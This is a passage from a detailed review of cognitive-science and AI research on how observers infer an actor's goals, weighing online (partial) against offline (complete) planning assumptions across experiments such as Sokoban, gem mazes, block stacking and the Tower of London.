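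The descriptions given to observers could be truthful. For an experiment on the Tower of London puzzle, Zhang planned to ask 120 people to form a complete plan before their first move and another 120 simply to solve the puzzle. Recordings of Sokoban players given the same two instructions would probably contain some identical sequences of moves. Researchers could show these to observers with the correct description of each player. The thesis recommends experiments that vary the observed actor's preferences and habits to learn how people adjust their inferences.

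A few other changes would make the results easier to interpret. None of the observers, or only some, should have played the maps, so that researchers can measure the effect of memory. The recordings should include several real choices and the wait before the first move, so that observers can compare early and late pauses. The scoring should include a coin flip as a baseline, and a measure such as squared error would limit the effect of a few confident mistakes on the total.

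The preregistration for the 2024 experiment also includes a proposal to divide participants into two groups by how rationally they played and check whether different models fit the two groups. If people project their own way of planning onto others, those who plan further ahead should give answers closer to an offline model's.

### Later studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison in Sokoban or run a similar test. The papers Zhang lists for those years cover other problems, including observers who act to gather information, goals arranged in hierarchies, and assistants that infer a person's goal in order to help. A proposed student project at Monash University, *human active goal recognition*, would test whether Zhang's 2025 model of information-gathering observers also describes how people choose what to look at and update their beliefs.

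*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) reports a separate Sokoban experiment, in which participants watched 15 scenarios, some with one box and some with two, and predicted where the player was pushing the boxes. Some participants also rated the likelihood of each goal and answered questions about why the player would or would not be pursuing it. The experiment concerns how to explain an inferred goal, so it doesn't compare planning assumptions. However, using boards with two boxes in the fairer test would create more opportunities for a short search to go wrong.

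*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) continues research on timing in robotics by inferring where a person wants a robot to go from when the person steps in to correct its movement. It compares a model that uses only this timing, one that uses only where the person grasps the robot's gripper and how fast they move it, and one that uses both. The timing depends on when the person judges that the robot is going the wrong way, so it gives no direct evidence about how far ahead people expect another actor to plan.

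## How do observers interpret detours and failed plans?

Long detours test observers' assumptions better than single pushes in Sokoban do. If people watch someone walk past a key, open a door and then come back for the key, their guesses along the way can show whether they see the trip as one bad plan or a series of slips.

### A pilot with eight people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess an actor's goal in a maze game with doors, keys and three gems. The participants watched ten paths, six of which contained a detour or ended in failure, and judged the goal every six steps. The researchers compared the average judgements with the inferences of two models: SIPS, which tracks hypothetical partial plans, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL), which infers the reward that best explains an actor's behaviour. Each possible reward corresponded to one gem, and BIRL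 scored moves with an offline Boltzmann policy.

Across all ten paths, people's average judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with BIRL. On the path where the actor goes back for a key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. When the actor turned round, the most probable goal switched from the yellow gem to the blue one for both people and SIPS, while BIRL still gave yellow a high probability.

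An invented example shows why. Suppose that just before the actor turns back, the yellow gem is 10 steps ahead of her and the blue gem is 20 steps away by the route behind her. With the discounting and noise the researchers used for their detailed comparisons, and only two directions to choose from, an actor who wants yellow takes the first step back 41% of the time, and one who wants blue takes it 53% of the time. That step is only 1.3 times as likely if she wants blue, and six steps back are about 4 times as likely. An observer who thought yellow eight times as likely as blue at the turn would still think it twice as likely after six steps back.

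SIPS reacts faster because it models noise in the actor's search for a plan. An actor with an open route to the yellow gem would almost never form a plan that leads away from it, so a step or two in the other direction is enough to make the yellow gem an unlikely goal.

Discounting partly explains why BIRL is slow. Without discounting, and with β = 1, each step back would favour blue by more than 7 to 1. But each earlier step away from the key would have counted against blue by the same factor, so the actor would have to retrace all of them before the two gems were equally likely. Changing β strengthens or weakens a Boltzmann observer's reaction to both halves of the trip together, so no value makes the trip out unsurprising for someone who wants blue and also makes the trip back decisive.

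The pilot supports this explanation, but the size of the gap between 0.89 and 0.51 is uncertain. With eight people, one person's change of mind can move the average by 0.125. The correlation of 0.99 comes from a handful of moments on a single path. One reviewer of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper objected that the researchers had hand-crafted the failed and suboptimal paths. Hand-crafted paths are useful for finding where two models disagree, but not for estimating how often they would disagree about ordinary behaviour.

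The baseline was also an imperfect offline planner. The game has around 100,000 states, too many for the researchers' standard policy calculation to converge, so they used an "oracle" version that updates values only for states in the recorded paths. This ensures that the policy can reach the goal, but its values may be wrong for routes that no recorded actor took. The reported correlations with people's judgements don't include PRP, which the researchers ran on some of the same paths. The correlation of 0.51 is therefore for one approximate, discounted policy, and a better offline model might have come closer to people's judgements.

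### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues followed the pilot with two larger experiments and a model that allows for three kinds of mistake:

- **Mistaken goals.** At each step, the actor may confuse her goal with a similar one, or correct an earlier confusion. Someone spelling "cower" might stack the letters as "cwoer".
- **Mistaken plans.** The actor draws a random search budget and follows a partial plan, as in SIPS.
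- **Mistaken actions.** With a small probability, the actor does something other than the planned action, chosen at random from the alternatives.

The researchers then removed one kind of mistake at a time. In the model without mistaken plans, the actor always plans completely but can still slip. Comparing this model with the full one comes closer to isolating the planning assumption than the Sokoban comparison did, because both models allow for the same kind of slip. The researchers also tested a Boltzmann policy with a fixed penalty per step.

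The first experiment used the gem game. The researchers recruited 20 people and analysed data from 18, each of whom watched 16 paths. At each pause, participants selected the gem or gems that seemed most likely, and the researchers divided the probability equally among the selected gems. Someone who thought red was 70% likely and yellow 30% likely had to choose red alone or give both the same weight. In the second experiment, an actor stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five listed words. The researchers recruited 32 people and analysed data from 27, each of whom watched 10 of 16 sequences.

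In an early version of the study, the researchers adjusted each model's settings separately for every path or sequence. The full model then had correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 with people's judgements in the two games. This gives a model a lot of freedom to fit the data, especially one with three kinds of mistake to adjust, so the high correlations are weak evidence that it would predict people's judgements of new paths equally well.

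The overall figures mix several kinds of mistake. The table separates them, using the comparisons from the early version.

| What went wrong | Gem game | Block-stacking game |
|---|---|---|
| A bad plan that the actor could not undo | Full model fits best | Not tested separately |
| A bad plan that the actor corrected | Full model fits best | Other models fit slightly better, and the Boltzmann policy does well |
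| A slip | Models with only action mistakes fit slightly better | Other models fit slightly better |
| A confused goal | Not tested | Full model fits best |

Only the two results for bad plans in the gem game give much support to limited planning. On those paths, models that allowed only for action mistakes fitted much worse than the full model. The results for misspelt words show that people also allow for spelling mistakes. Participants favoured "cower" as soon as all its letters were in the tower, even in the wrong order, whereas the Boltzmann policy gave "cower" and "power" equal weight until the actor corrected the spelling. An actor who planned every move in advance could make the same mistake, so this result doesn't show how far ahead people expect her to search.

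In the block-stacking game, an actor with a bad plan had to undo only one or two actions. A model with action noise can explain such a short detour as a slip, so these plans were poor tests. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is why the Boltzmann policy did well there.

#### An actor stuck at a door

In one path from the gem game, the actor has one key and could collect two more. She uses the key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, walks up to the second, and is stuck. As soon as she opened the first door, people concluded that she wanted the red gem. At that moment, the Boltzmann policy lowered the probability of red and raised the probability of yellow, which was now the only gem she could reach without a key.

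Sokoban observers might not have noticed that a goal was unreachable, but an unreachable goal is harder to miss when the actor is standing at a locked door without a key. People's confidence that red was the goal therefore suggests they accept that an actor can pursue a goal in a way that makes it impossible to reach. It doesn't show that they think the actor's search for a plan was short, because someone who believed that one key would open both doors could have planned the whole route and ended up in the same place. None of the comparison models included an actor with a complete plan based on a false belief.

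The paths with irreversible mistakes share the problem that distorted the Sokoban scores, because no plan for the red gem exists once the actor is stuck. The paths with backtracking avoid this problem because she can still reach the gem she wants. The full model also fitted people's judgments best on the backtracking paths, and these results are the strongest evidence from the experiments that observers allow for limited planning. They come from one of four groups of paths in one game, with 18 observers.

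The actor in the full model also uses a particular heuristic, the distance through the maze if the doors are ignored. As in Sokoban, a stricter test would keep the heuristic fixed and vary only the search budget.

### When the goal could be any word

A later experiment comes close to that comparison, though it was designed to answer a different question. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked how people think of possible goals without being given a list. They showed 100 people an actor stacking lettered blocks and told them that the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters. At each pause, participants could type new guesses or remove old ones. Fifty people watched each of the 16 scenarios. The researchers discarded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because the participants never updated their guesses or only added to them.

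They compared people's guesses with three models:

- Exact inference considers every word that the blocks can spell.
- Bottom-up guessing completes partial words in the towers without asking whether the actor's moves make sense for the resulting word.
- Open-ended SIPS makes guesses in the same way, then weighs them by how well they explain the moves.

The researchers measured agreement by *intersection over union*. They added up the smaller of the model's and the people's probabilities for each word, then divided by the sum of the larger ones. The score is one when the two distributions are identical.

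They avoided the usual correlation because it rises when a model gives zero to words that nobody considers. Suppose people give one word 0.8 and another 0.2, and a model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The correlation over those two words is −1. If we add 798 words that both people and the model give zero, the correlation is 0.47, while intersection over union stays at 0.25. With only three such words, the correlation is 0.25. The correlations for the five-word game in Alanqary and colleagues' study may therefore somewhat overstate agreement on the plausible words.

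Open-ended SIPS scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for bottom-up guessing. Two random halves of the participants agreed at 0.44, so even the best model left much unexplained.

People considered whether moves made sense. In one scenario, the actor stacked M on F, which someone spelling "make" or "fake" would have no reason to do. People shifted towards "take", as did the two models that reason about plans. Bottom-up guessing did not produce this shift. People were also slow to drop early guesses such as "atom" and "custom" when the first few blocks had misleadingly suggested them.

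Exact inference and open-ended SIPS assume the same actor, who keeps improving a policy with a limited search. Their scores differ because of how the observer finds candidate words, so these results don't compare offline with online planning. The researchers' tests of the model's settings are more relevant. They tried search budgets from 5 to 500 steps and found that larger budgets matched people better.

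People's guesses therefore fitted an actor who planned well. This result counts against the idea that people always expect a very short search, but it is compatible with the gem game results because the block scenarios contained misleading moves and were not built around bad plans. People may start by assuming competence and consider a bad plan only when someone turns back or gets stuck.

The model also fitted people's judgments slightly worse when its actor searched with A\* than when the actor explored outwards from the current state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not represent another person's search in detail when there are many possible goals. An observer could expect others to overlook things without imagining the steps of their search.

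### Good fits from complete plans

Models that assume complete plans can also match people closely. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people about someone rearranging a small stack of blocks. In some trials, participants saw one or two hands on the blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person wanted. In others, they saw the final arrangement and judged which of two actions came first. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with participants' answers.

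That model finds plans that run from the first action to the finished arrangement, and a plan's probability falls exponentially with the energy it takes. The closest competing model does the same but leaves out gravity, so it can't predict that removing one block will drop the blocks above it into place. Both models assume complete plans, and the experiment tests whether people take the physics into account.

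The full model in the gem game also had a correlation of 0.88, but the two figures come from different tasks, so the match doesn't mean the planning assumptions are equally good. It does suggest that a high correlation alone is poor evidence for limited planning. The relevant test is to change only the planning assumption and measure how far the fit drops on behaviour where that change should matter.

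### Familiar movements

Neither planning assumption explains people's responses well in an experiment with a robot arm. Berkovitz and Parush showed 30 people an arm moving towards one of two objects that were equally far from it. Participants pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which object the arm would reach, and could not change their answer. Everyone saw the same 14 movements in random order, seven towards each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

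People tended to respond fastest to the movement that stayed farthest from the other object. For one object this was the straight line, and for the other it was the most curved and least efficient path. They were slowest when a movement began along the same course as a movement towards the other object, even though they saw only one movement at a time.

In *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, Treger and Kaminka recreated the movements in a simulation and ran several published algorithms on them. For each movement, they found the point after which an algorithm always gave the correct object a probability above one half, and compared these points with people's average response times. PRP, mirroring and Masters and Sardina's method all produced exactly the same points, which explained 39% of the variation in response times (R² = 0.39). For movements towards one of the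 objects, these points explained only 9%. A fourth method, based on how clearly a movement reveals its goal, explained 5% overall.

The three methods gave identical results because of the set-up. Both objects were equally far from the starting point, and the path so far is the same length whichever object the arm is heading for, so only the remaining distance can differ. All three methods therefore give an object a probability above one half once the arm is closer to it than to the other, however differently they calculate that probability. The poor fit counts against this simple rule, but it isn't three independent failures. Comparing the probabilities with people's confidence during the movement might have distinguished the methods.

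An online planner would probably do no better, since limited planning gives the arm no reason to curve on an open table.

#### Matching a movement to known plans

Treger and Kaminka propose that people first ask which known movement they are seeing, and only then where it leads. Their algorithm has a library of known paths to each object. If the movement so far matches a path in the library, that path scores one. Otherwise, the algorithm imagines the arm moving from its present position to the nearest point on the known path and then taking the cheapest route to the object. The score is

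cost of the ideal plan / (cost so far + cost of joining the known path + cost of the rest)

Each object gets the score of its best-matching path. With an empty library, the method reduces to mirroring.

The researchers call the algorithm "offline" because it takes a set of observations and returns a probability for each goal, without a procedure for updating its previous answer. To follow a movement as it unfolded, they ran the algorithm on longer and longer portions of it. "Offline" describes the observer and doesn't mean that the actor planned everything in advance, although the algorithm does assume complete paths to each object, either remembered or newly computed.

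With all 14 movements in its library, the algorithm explained 69% of the variation in response times. It explained 80% when the researchers removed each movement from the library before testing the algorithm on it. This matches the situation of an observer who had seen the other movements but not the one being tested. The library also explains why people responded more slowly to overlapping movements. The early part of such a movement matches known paths to both objects, so the algorithm can't yet identify the goal.

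The comparison has only 14 data points. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.14 to 0.87 for the three older methods and 0.54 to 0.94 for the library method with all 14 movements. The library method has the higher estimate, but the intervals overlap widely. Treger and Kaminka also designed their algorithm after seeing how people had responded, and they caution that they tested it against people in only one task.

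Their explanation depends on people learning the library during the experiment. Only two of the 14 movements were straight, so everyone had seen a curved one by the third trial. The researchers didn't measure what each person had learned by each trial. But the idea fits the Sokoban results, where a model based on how participants had played predicted their judgements almost as well as the best online planner.

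People could have learned in the same way during the gem game. Each participant saw all 16 paths in random order, and two of the four groups of paths contained bad plans. After seeing a few of these, an observer might expect the next actor to forget a key, even without believing that people generally plan only a little way ahead. Comparing participants' judgments of the first path they saw with their judgments of later ones would show whether they allowed for bad plans from the start.

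## Why would observers expect an actor to plan while acting?

Observers may expect online planning because people do plan that way, which observers know from watching others or from their own experience. The assumption might also spare them the work of finding a complete plan for every goal. Or they may have no view about planning and just expect people to make mistakes, in which case an online model would fit their judgements only because it allows for them.

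### How people solve the Tower of London

In *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023) studied how people plan in a puzzle with three balls and three pegs. The pegs hold one, two and three balls, and the player moves one ball at a time until the balls match a target arrangement. The researchers used 117 problems whose shortest solutions take between four and seven moves. The 239 participants each solved 39 of them.

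The researchers asked 130 participants to form a complete plan before their first move, and after each problem told them whether they had found a shortest solution. They asked the other 109 simply to solve the problems. The full planners took about 11 seconds longer to make their first move and solved the problems in 1.16 fewer moves on average. According to Zhang's thesis, 61% of their first moves were optimal, compared with 44% in the other group. (The conference paper gives 62% and 46%.)

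So people can plan further ahead than they normally bother to. But a poor first move doesn't prove that someone moved before finishing a plan, because a player who doesn't mind a few extra moves could work out a complete but wasteful route and then follow it. The feedback also gave the full planners, but not the others, a reason to look for the shortest solution, so the instruction to plan may not explain the whole difference.

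#### Predicting the first move

The researchers also tested how well different planners predicted people's first moves. The offline planners included A\* and breadth-first search, which examines states in order of their distance from the start. The online planners included A-LH and planners that always look a fixed number of moves ahead, from one to seven. The online planners predicted first moves better in both groups, and A-LH did best. Among the fixed-depth planners, looking four moves ahead best predicted the full planners' first moves, and looking three moves ahead best predicted the other group's. This suggests that the instruction made people think a little further ahead.

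The offline planners did worse than random guessing, even for the people who had been asked to plan offline. Much of this result could come from the scoring, so it may not be strong evidence against offline planning. An offline planner returns one plan and therefore predicts one first move. The researchers spread 5% of the probability evenly over the available moves and left the rest on the predicted move. With four moves available, the predicted move gets a probability of 0.9625 and each of the others gets 0.0125.

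If 61% of people make the predicted move, the planner's average loss is 1.73 nats per person, compared with 1.39 for a random guess among four moves. The planner would have to predict the moves of at least 69% of people correctly to beat random guessing. Its loss would also be high if a problem had two equally short solutions and many people chose the one it didn't predict.

A-LH avoids such confident errors because it chooses moves with a softmax rule. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better-chosen noise rather than limited search, as in the Sokoban comparison. The researchers also devised the analysis of first moves after running the experiment.

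#### Predicting how long people think

The results for thinking times are less consistent. For each planner, the researchers tested whether the number of states it examined predicted how long people took before their first move. They compared these predictors using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The table shows the difference between each predictor's score and the best score for that group, so lower is better. A difference of ten is usually strong evidence for the better predictor.

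| Predictor of thinking time | Asked to plan fully | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A-LH | 0 | 87 |
| A\* | 4 | 83 |
| Breadth-first search | 38 | 101 |
| Looking one move ahead | 597 | 78 |
| Length of the shortest solution | 47 | 114 |
| Starting arrangement | 584 | 0 |

The starting arrangement is whether the balls begin on one, two or three pegs, which determines how many can move. When participants were not instructed to plan fully, this arrangement predicted their thinking times better than any planner did. A-LH did no better than A\*.

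These results still give some support to online planning. When people were instructed to plan fully, the length of the solution predicted their thinking time well, and the starting arrangement predicted it poorly. Without that instruction, the reverse was true. Someone choosing only the next move has more to consider when more balls can move, but a longer solution gives them no reason to think longer.

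However, the times don't show that people searched the way A-LH does. When the researchers fitted the predictors to each person's times separately, no predictor fitted anyone well without the instruction. An observer who knew how people usually approach this puzzle might reasonably expect them to move before finishing a plan, but would have little basis for predicting exactly how far they had searched.

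### How far ahead people look in other tasks

When the Sokoban observers played the game themselves, they took an average of 15.23 steps before declaring an impossible puzzle unsolvable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of them were planning online, though a minority saw that a puzzle was impossible before they moved. Some of the others may have formed a complete plan that overlooked a wall, or moved to explore because steps carried no penalty.

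A-LH took an average of 35.78 steps to give up on the same puzzles, more than twice as many as people. The researchers suggest that people in online experiments are impatient. The model matched people more closely on solvable puzzles. People thought for 2.84 seconds with an easy goal and 7.75 seconds with a hard one. The model's times were 1.41 and 8.24 seconds, after the researchers converted its search into seconds.

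People also plan further ahead when a problem requires it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people problems that required planning through one to eight subgoals. People tended to begin with a plan just deep enough for the problem, instead of planning to the same depth every time. Someone who plans this way would make few of the mistakes that distinguish online from offline planning.

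*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews other influences on search. People plan less deeply under time pressure, and they tend to stop considering a plan that begins with a large loss, even if later gains would outweigh it. In a board game similar to noughts and crosses, experts search more deeply than beginners. Chess players spend more time on positions where further thought is likely to improve their move, and stronger players do this more.

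Some people may hardly look ahead at all. *No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026) compared two explanations for why people find some Tower of London problems harder than others. One was AICON, a robot-control method that reacts to the current position without simulating future moves. It chooses the action with the strongest immediate effect on reaching the goal, which can include moving a ball that is in the way. The other was a search that works forward from the start and backward from the target at once, with difficulty measured by the number of positions it visits before the two halves meet.

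Among 155 healthy people, the search predicted the order of difficulty at least as well as AICON. Among patients with Parkinson's disease, mild cognitive impairment or a stroke, AICON predicted it better, although the advantage was not statistically significant for those with mild cognitive impairment. These results suggest that healthy people look ahead in this puzzle, but they don't show whether people finish looking ahead before they move, because the researchers compared the difficulty of whole problems.

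Migacev and colleagues also describe a follow-up study, *Modeling Human Sequential Decision-Making in the Tower of London* (Zhang, Liu and Kulic, 2025). It found that planning depth varied between people and between problems, and that problem structure accounted for most of the variation.

Accounting for such variation can also improve predictions outside puzzles. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway. They compared a standard model, in which people consider all future rewards, with a new one that mixes several planning depths in proportions that depend on the situation. The new model raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% in the crossing task and from 63% to 72% on the highway.

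An observer who understood all this would adjust how much search she assumes for each actor. She would expect fewer planning mistakes from an expert with plenty of time than from a hurried beginner. Researchers could test this by showing observers the same detour and describing the actor as an expert to some and as a beginner to others. If both groups interpret the detour the same way, they are probably not using detailed knowledge of how people plan.

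### Simulating the actor or using a theory

People could apply what they know about planning in two ways. According to *simulation theory*, an observer imagines having the actor's goal and uses her own planning to work out what she would do. According to *theory-theory*, she uses general beliefs about people, for example that they head for the nearest door and often forget their keys.

The Sokoban results fit either account. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may infer goals by drawing on their own planning, because the model based on participants' own play succeeded. But that model pools everyone's moves, so its success shows that observers expect roughly what people in general do, which they could know from general experience.

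To test for self-simulation, researchers would have to link each person's judgements to that person's own play. Suppose half the players push the box left when aiming for goal A, and the other half push it right. If observers simulate themselves, those who pushed left should treat someone else's left push as stronger evidence for A than those who pushed right do. But an observer might simply remember her own game and use it as evidence of how people play, so it would be better if observers judged new maps before playing them.

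Previous research gives some support to both accounts. In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) discuss work by the psychologist Boaz Keysar showing that people often project their own view of a situation onto the person they are communicating with, as they would if they simulated that person carelessly. Zhang cites research by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggesting that even young children can form different models of different people, which they could not do by simulating only themselves.

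Some of the detours in the earlier examples are also hard to explain by simulation. An observer who sees the whole corridor knows that the badge is to the west. If she imagines wanting the meeting room and plans with what she knows, she will imagine walking west. To explain someone walking east, she has to imagine planning less carefully. An observer who already believes that people forget badges can explain the mistake without imagining this.

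Simulation does not always favour online planning either. An observer who had just followed an instruction to plan fully might imagine the actor doing the same. The observer's assumption about the actor's planning would then depend on what the observer had been doing.

### Does expecting partial plans save effort?

An observer who assumes the actor has a complete plan has to find one, or at least know its cost. If she assumes a partial plan, she may only need to imagine the next few moves. Whether this saves effort depends on the problem and on how many partial plans she considers.

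With 30 imaginary actors per goal and an average search budget of 38 states, SIPS may examine about 1,140 states per goal to draw the first set of partial plans. PRP needs two complete plans per goal. If finding each plan takes a search of 300 states, PRP examines 600 states per goal. If it takes 100,000, PRP examines 200,000, far more than SIPS. Observers who prefer less work would therefore have a reason to assume online planning on large, difficult boards, but not on small ones.

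#### The tractability argument

Researchers have also asked whether inverse planning requires too much computation for people to do it at all. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He goes to the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and happily eats a candy bar. She quickly infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet.

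A calculation is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Blokpoel shows that Baker and colleagues' models for mazes are tractable, whether the actor has one goal, changes goals or passes through subgoals. In each model, a move depends directly on only a few hidden facts, so the observer can process the moves in order without considering every possible history.

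These models assume that an actor has only one goal, or one subgoal, at a time. If she can have several at once, as the boy did, the number of combinations doubles with each possible goal, so twenty possible goals give more than a million combinations. Blokpoel proves that finding the most probable combination is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

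The proof starts with one of those problems, 3SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving up to three statements, the task is to decide whether some choice of which statements are true satisfies every condition. Blokpoel turns each statement into a goal that the actor either has or lacks, and each condition into an action that she takes only if her goals satisfy it. An observer who sees all the actions must find a combination of goals that satisfies every condition, so explaining the behaviour amounts to solving the original problem.

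Two limits make the calculation manageable again: the actor pursues only a few goals at once, and one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest. Seeing fewer actions or reducing the number of possible values for each goal doesn't help.

This argument doesn't favour online planning. Blokpoel's proofs take the probability of each action under each combination of goals as given, but observers who assume online planning get those probabilities differently from those who assume offline planning. The computation needed to find complete plans or simulate partial ones comes before the calculation that Blokpoel analyses.

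The argument also can't show how people actually infer goals. It identifies conditions under which people could do the calculation exactly, but they might use another method even when those conditions hold. They might also approximate, though Blokpoel replies that approximating this kind of inference can be intractable too, and that if people do approximate, psychologists should study the approximation as the real theory. Blokpoel suggests testing whether people take longer to infer goals when the behaviour is more ambiguous. This would test whether ambiguity makes goal inference harder, but not which planning assumption people use.

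#### Using simple models first

Pöppel and Kopp examined computational demands more directly by comparing observers' models on people's movements through mazes. In one condition, players could see the whole maze and where their exit was. In another, they saw four possible exits but could not tell which was theirs until it came into view. In a third, they were uncertain about the path.

Pöppel and Kopp compared a full Bayesian model, which considered all possible beliefs and goals together, with a method that switched between simpler models. Each simpler model made a convenient assumption about what the player knew, and the method changed models only when the current one no longer explained the player's behaviour well enough. They found that switching needed less computation and predicted the players' moves better.

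An observer could treat planning in the same way, by assuming that the actor is following an efficient route and considering a short search only when the actor does something that the route can't explain. This would fit the gem game, where observers inferred the goal that an efficient route suggested until the actor turned back. It would also resemble Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that observers look at moves first and consider pauses only if the moves are uninformative.

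However, Pöppel and Kopp tested how well the models predicted the players, not whether human observers switch between models. Researchers could test for switching by having observers count backwards while they watch, which would leave them less attention for the actor. If observers switch to save effort, counting should make them slower to recognise a bad plan. If they assume partial plans from the start because those take less effort, counting should make them more likely to do so.

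### Other explanations for a detour

Observers may be able to explain a detour without assuming a short search. The actor who walks to the locked meeting room and turns back may have made a slip, thought the door was open, changed her mind, failed to notice the lock, or followed a habit. For each explanation, the table gives an observation that would help distinguish it from planning again after a short search.

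| Explanation | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|
| Action noise | Wrong steps go in various directions and are as common where nothing in the layout is misleading |
| False belief | She turns back only after learning something new, such as by trying the handle |
| Changed goal | She walks past the badge and into the kitchen |
| Inattention | Pointing out the lock prevents the trip, but giving her more time to think does not |
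| Habit | She makes the trip on a familiar route whichever room she wants, but not in a building she doesn't know |

Asking observers only which goal the actor has would not separate all of these explanations, because observers could agree about her goal but disagree about why she went the wrong way. Her walk east suggests that she wants the meeting room whether she thinks the door is open, doesn't notice the lock, or hasn't searched far enough to think of the badge.

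#### False beliefs and missing information

Where an actor turns back can be a useful clue. If she stops halfway along an empty corridor, with nothing new in sight, she has probably reconsidered her plan. If she stops only when the door handle doesn't turn, she may have believed the door was unlocked. But an online planner can also follow her first plan all the way to the door, so turning back there doesn't rule out a short search. It would help to show beforehand that she knows about the lock, for example by having her read a sign.

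A detour can be part of a good plan. In Pöppel and Kopp's mazes, a player who doesn't know which exit is hers may have to walk towards one to see whether it's the right one, and turn back if it isn't. An observer who thinks the player knew everything would mistake this detour for a planning error.

#### A new goal or a new plan

Whether an actor has changed her goal can depend on how the observer describes that goal. Blokpoel gives the example of someone who looks in the fridge, closes it, puts on her coat and leaves. An observer may infer that she has given up on cooking and is going out to eat. Her goal has changed if it was to cook, but if it was to have dinner, only her plan has changed. Researchers who want to distinguish a new goal from a new plan have to state the possible goals before the actor turns back.

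A disturbance could help distinguish an actor who is committed to one goal from one who keeps choosing whichever goal is easiest to reach. Suppose the actor is close to an open meeting room when a moving walkway unexpectedly carries her back to the kitchen door. If she is committed to the meeting room, she will plan a new route there. If she keeps choosing the easiest goal, she may go into the kitchen. When people usually return to their original goal after a disturbance, observers have reason to interpret other turns as new plans too. Researchers could show observers the same disturbance and ask where they expect the actor to go next.

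#### Inattention

An actor who overlooks something may still plan carefully. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes drivers who first choose which objects to pay attention to, then plan as if the others did not exist. In a simple driving game, a car can slip sideways on ice and hit something. A driver who pays attention to everything avoids both patches of ice on the road. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, and one with a strong tendency crosses both.

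The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies and tried to recover those tendencies from their routes. This worked better for objects that mattered less. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easy to detect, but a tendency to ignore parked cars was harder, because hitting one is so bad that most drivers have good reason to attend to them anyway. Since these drivers were simulated, the results don't show whether human observers explain mistakes this way.

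More time to think should help a driver who stopped searching too early, but not one whose mental model of the road leaves out the ice. This distinction is less clear in the models of the gem game, where an actor who searches only briefly behaves as if she had not noticed the doors. The board game model reviewed by Kuperwajs and colleagues includes both kinds of mistake, since it searches only a limited number of moves ahead and randomly leaves out some patterns on the board before the search begins.

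#### Habit

Habit can produce the same purposeful-looking walk, because someone who goes to the meeting room every morning may set off towards it without planning at all. Planning and habit can also work together. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the *plan-until-habit* model, in which a person plans a few steps ahead and then relies on past experience to judge what lies beyond. If the meeting room door was always open before, experience could lead her towards it even though she knows it now needs a badge.

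Habit can make the walk less informative about the goal. With the usual SIPS settings, someone who wants the meeting room walks to the locked door about 1% of the time, and someone who wants the kitchen almost never does. If people also walk there out of habit 1% of the time, whichever room they want, the probabilities become about 2% and 1%. With equal priors, the meeting room is then 67% probable, whereas it would be almost certain if a short search were the only explanation for the walk.

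#### Asking what happens next

Kim and colleagues note that different combinations of rewards and planning processes can produce the same behaviour. Similarly, each of these explanations can account for the same detour, so researchers need to find out what observers expect in other situations. They could stop the recording when the actor turns back from the locked door and ask observers where she will go next. Observers who think she has changed her goal should expect her to go to the kitchen. Those who think she has reconsidered her plan, or has just discovered the lock, should expect her to pick up the badge and return to the door.

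To separate these last two explanations, the researchers could ask about a second meeting room, with another lock that she clearly knows about and another badge some way off in the wrong direction. Observers who think she was only mistaken about the first door should expect her to fetch the badge straight away. Those who think she tends to set off before she has finished planning should expect her to make the same kind of mistake again.

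## Which assumption helps machines find the true goal?

A goal-recognition program can be designed to match people's judgements or to find the actor's true goal, and these aims can call for different planning assumptions. To find the true goal, the program needs an assumption that fits how the actor plans, even if human observers would assume something else. Suppose people watch a delivery robot turn left at the junction in the earlier example and judge that it is heading for A because the left road looks shorter. If the robot computed its whole route before setting off, the probability of A is only 0.03, and a program that matched people's judgements would make the same mistake.

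### The 2020 benchmarks

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested how often SIPS found the true goal in four simulated tasks. They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL), the offline model from their pilot study. The tasks were the gem game, the block-stacking game, Taxi (a driver carries a passenger across a small grid) and Intrusion Detection (a hacker pursues one of 20 sets of attacks on up to ten servers). A\* produced some of the test paths. The online planner that SIPS assumes produced the rest, using the same settings, which gave SIPS an advantage.

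Most of the tasks have too many states for BIRL to solve completely, so ordinary BIRL updated randomly chosen states. The researchers also ran the oracle version from the pilot, which requires the test paths in advance. The table gives the share of paths on which each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter, half and three quarters of the path.

| Task | SIPS | Ordinary BIRL | Oracle BIRL |
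|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.53, 0.56, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.86 |
| Gems (3 goals) | 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.60, 0.80 |
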